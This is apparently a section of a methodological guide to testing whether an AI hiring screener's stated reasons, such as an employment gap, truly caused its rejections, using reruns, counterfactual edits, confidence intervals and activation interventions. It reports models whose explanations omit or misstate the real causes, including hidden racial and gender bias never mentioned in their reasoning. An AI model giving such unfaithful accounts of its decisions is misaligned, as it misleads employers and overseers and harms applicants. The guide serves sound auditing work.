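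*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models about employment gaps, and all of them favoured the view that candidates with gaps perform as well as those without. But a model can endorse that view and still reject people with gaps, so asking models for their opinion can't replace this test.

The test should use the employer's real prompt, since a model may behave differently with a simplified one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models with almost no racial or gender bias in simple hiring tests became biased when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups.

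### 2. Ask for the reason in several fresh sessions

In the original conversation, the model can see its earlier explanation and tends to repeat it. The employer therefore submits the unchanged application in 50 new sessions and records each decision and reason. If the model rejects the applicant 40 times and cites the gap in 34 of those rejections, the reason is stable.

If the model cited the gap 14 times, a missing certificate 14 times and a weak cover letter 12 times, we shouldn't trust any of these explanations on its own. Every run starts from the same state, as in the guessing game with ten options, so the real reasons can differ between runs only if the model reasons in writing before it decides.

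The employer should also vary the wording of the question. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), models judged whether two records described the same thing and ranked the features behind their decisions. ChatGPT-5's rankings under different prompts had an average rank correlation of only about 0.6. But giving the same reason every time doesn't show that the reason is true, since a model could just be repeating a common theory about hiring.

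### 3. Remove the cited feature and rerun

The employer now extends the applicant's previous job by 14 months to close the gap, and runs this version 50 times. The model rejects it 22 times, so the rejection rate falls by 36 percentage points, from 80% to 44%.

Some of this difference could be chance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for a 95% interval around the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ runs:

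(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the two versions of the application, this gives

0.36 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/50 + 0.44 × 0.56/50) = 0.36 ± 0.18,

so the interval runs from about 18 to 54 points. It excludes zero and is entirely above the 10 points that the employer had decided would matter.

Bowyer and colleagues warn that this formula gives intervals that are too narrow when data points are few. In their simulations of a single rate with 100 data points, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If every run has the same outcome, the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which correct for small samples, or Bayesian ones. Combining Wilson intervals for the two rates gives an interval of about 17 to 52 points, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

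The employer also needs to test a neutral edit, such as a new layout or a reworded list of hobbies. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found that models' decisions were unstable when the same evidence appeared in a different form. If the neutral edit lowers rejections as much as closing the gap does, the drop is not evidence that the gap caused the rejections.

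Three practical details can affect the result:

- If the software always picks the most probable word, the 50 runs may be near copies of one another. None of Rastogi's 1,264 unedited reruns changed the model's choice. The employer would then have to make many harmless variations of each version and run those.
- A yes-or-no decision can hide a real effect. In tests by Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted it every time. Scores are therefore worth collecting in separate runs, though a change in score that never changes the decision can't explain a rejection.
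- Someone should read a sample of the answers. Rastogi's software at first misread 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, recording the option a model had rejected as its choice. With that error, six of the study's comparisons would have been significant instead of four.

### 4. Add it to applications that lack it

Running one application 50 times can show that the gap affects that application, but no number of runs can show that the model penalises gaps in general. A general claim needs many applications, and the sample size is the number of applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, used 24,024 paired job postings to measure each model's racial bias.

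The employer could take 30 applications without gaps, insert a 14-month gap into each, and measure how much each one's rejection rate changes. Applications that the model rejects only some of the time are the most useful, because the rejection rate can't rise for one that it always rejects.

If rejections rise for most of them, the model probably treats gaps as a fault. If they don't, the gap may matter only in combination with something else in the original application, such as a short work history. The explanation would then be incomplete, a problem the sufficiency test is also designed to detect.

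### 5. Edit features the model did not cite

Karvonen and Marks found that, in one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. For the 63 résumés they examined where changing the race or gender signal reversed the decision, the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer who tested only the reasons the model gave would have missed the bias.

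Suppose the employer replaces the name of the applicant's university and the model rejects this version 38 times out of 50, compared with 40 for the original. The difference is 4 percentage points, with an interval from −12 to 20. The interval includes zero, so the employer has not detected an effect. But it also includes 20 points, a large effect, so the employer can't conclude that the university makes no difference. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 530 runs of each version.

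Testing many features can instead produce false positives. If an employer runs independent tests on 20 features that have no effect, the chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero is about 64%. A surprising result therefore needs a second set of runs or a correction for the number of tests, like the one Rastogi used.

### 6. Ask another model to guess the reason

The employer gives a model from a different family the job advertisement, the application and the decision, but not the explanation, and asks for the most likely reason. If this second model names the gap in, say, 17 of 20 sessions, then by Nisbett and Wilson's standard the screening model's explanation may still be correct but is not evidence of self-knowledge. For the same purpose, the employer could use the generic-subject control and ask the screening model why AI systems in general might reject the application.

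A match with the outsider's guess does not show that the model lacked access to its reasons either. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) made this objection to Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants might have given the same answers as observers even if they could introspect. A reason is more informative if it passes the earlier tests but outsiders rarely guess it.

### 7. Where activations are available, test whether the model uses the feature

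If the screening model is open, the employer can also intervene inside it. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender. They averaged a model's activations over texts about each of two groups and used the difference to find a direction, u, that separates them. They then moved every activation v to a neutral point along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If applications with gaps average 6 and those without average 2, b is 4, and the edit sets every activation's value along u to 4.

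In the bookkeeping case, the employer would apply this edit while rerunning both versions of the application. If the model relies on that direction, the difference between 40 and 22 rejections should shrink. For comparison, the employer would also move the activations along an unrelated direction.

This test can also suggest why a feature matters. Karvonen and Marks found that some models favoured applicants affiliated with historically Black colleges. Intervening on a race direction derived from different texts removed most of this effect, which suggests that the colleges mattered largely because they signalled race. A gap might similarly matter because the model associates it with age or parenthood. Showing that the model's explanation draws on the same information as its decision would still require the shared-mechanism test.

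### What the results support

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Closing the gap removes most rejections and adding one elsewhere increases them. Neutral edits and uncited features have little effect. | Cause confirmed |
| Closing the gap clearly lowers rejections, but many remain, or an uncited feature also has a clear effect. | One cause among several |
| The gap has a clear effect, but other models given the same text usually name it too. | Correct but guessable by anyone |
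| Closing the gap has no effect large enough to matter, the interval is narrow, and no second cause is hiding the effect. | Rationalisation |
| The interval includes both zero and large effects, or neutral edits change the decision as much as closing the gap does. | Undecided |

More than one verdict can apply to the same explanation. In the invented case, the gap is one cause among several, because the model still rejects 22 of 50 applications without it. The explanation is also guessable by anyone, since the outside model usually gave the same reason. It is undecided whether the university matters.

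Even if the gap is confirmed as a cause of rejections, it may not have caused the original one, which was a single run. With the gap, the model rejects the application in 40 of 50 runs, and without it we would expect 22 rejections. If the gap never helps an applicant, it accounts for about 18 of the 40 rejections, or 45%. The employer can't tell whether the original rejection was one of those 18.

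### How the check can mislead

Most edits change more than one thing. Extending the applicant's previous job closes the gap but also gives her 14 more months of experience, which may be what changed the model's decision. Moving her earlier jobs forward in time avoids this, but makes her career start later and may make her seem younger. The employer should therefore close the gap in several ways, and also try a version that keeps the gap but adds 14 months of experience elsewhere. If that version reduces rejections as much as closing the gap does, the gap may not have been the cause.

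Some features are even harder to isolate. In the artificial CVs of *LIBERTy* (2026), a test set for explanations, gender affects the hiring label only through features such as education and work experience. Changing only the name would leave the main effects of gender in place. Changing the work history as well would capture them, but the employer could no longer tell which change had altered the decision.

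Another difficulty is that causes can substitute for each other. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B attributed the denial to the assets. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be denied because of the home.

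Arunkumar V tested 20 models' explanations of decisions that followed exact rules, so the real reasons were known. When a denial had several independent grounds, the explanations often gave one correctly and left out the rest. Of the explanations that stated one ground in full, 37% cited nothing the applicant could change to reverse the decision.

The same thing would make a true reason look like a rationalisation in the bookkeeping case. Suppose the model rejects applicants who have a gap or lack a certificate, and this applicant has both faults. Closing the gap or adding the certificate alone leaves the rejections at 40, but doing both reduces them to 10. The employer should test edits in pairs before calling a reason a rationalisation. Ten features make 45 pairs, so it helps to ask the model for every reason that would have been enough by itself, and to test those first. In Arunkumar V's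 tests, asking for every rule improved the explanations of all the open models that had room to improve. Adding a gap to otherwise strong applications would also help, since they have no second fault to hide its effect.

Other reasons are too vague to test. No particular edit would show whether the model rejected someone because she was "not a strong fit overall". The employer can ask what would have changed the decision, but the answer is a new claim, and confirming it would not confirm the original one. About 16% of the rejections in Rastogi's study only ranked an option below the chosen one, without saying that it lacked anything. When these were excluded, one of the four significant results was no longer significant.

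A model may also justify a decision without claiming that the justification caused it. "The job requires recent experience, and this application shows none for 14 months" could be a correct use of the employer's policy even if something else made the model reject the applicant. Rerunning the application can't refute a justification, so the employer has to judge it as an argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend this for self-explanations in general. Here, the employer would check whether the policy exists and applies to this job. To learn about causes, the employer should ask the model what influenced its decision, not why the decision was right.

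Justifications are easy to mistake for causes because a decision can change how someone sees the evidence for it. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched a teacher with a foreign accent behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent more and said it had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had affected how they judged the accent. A model already inclined to reject an applicant might likewise describe an ordinary gap as a serious concern. In that case, closing the gap would hardly change the number of rejections, and the model would probably find fault with something else.
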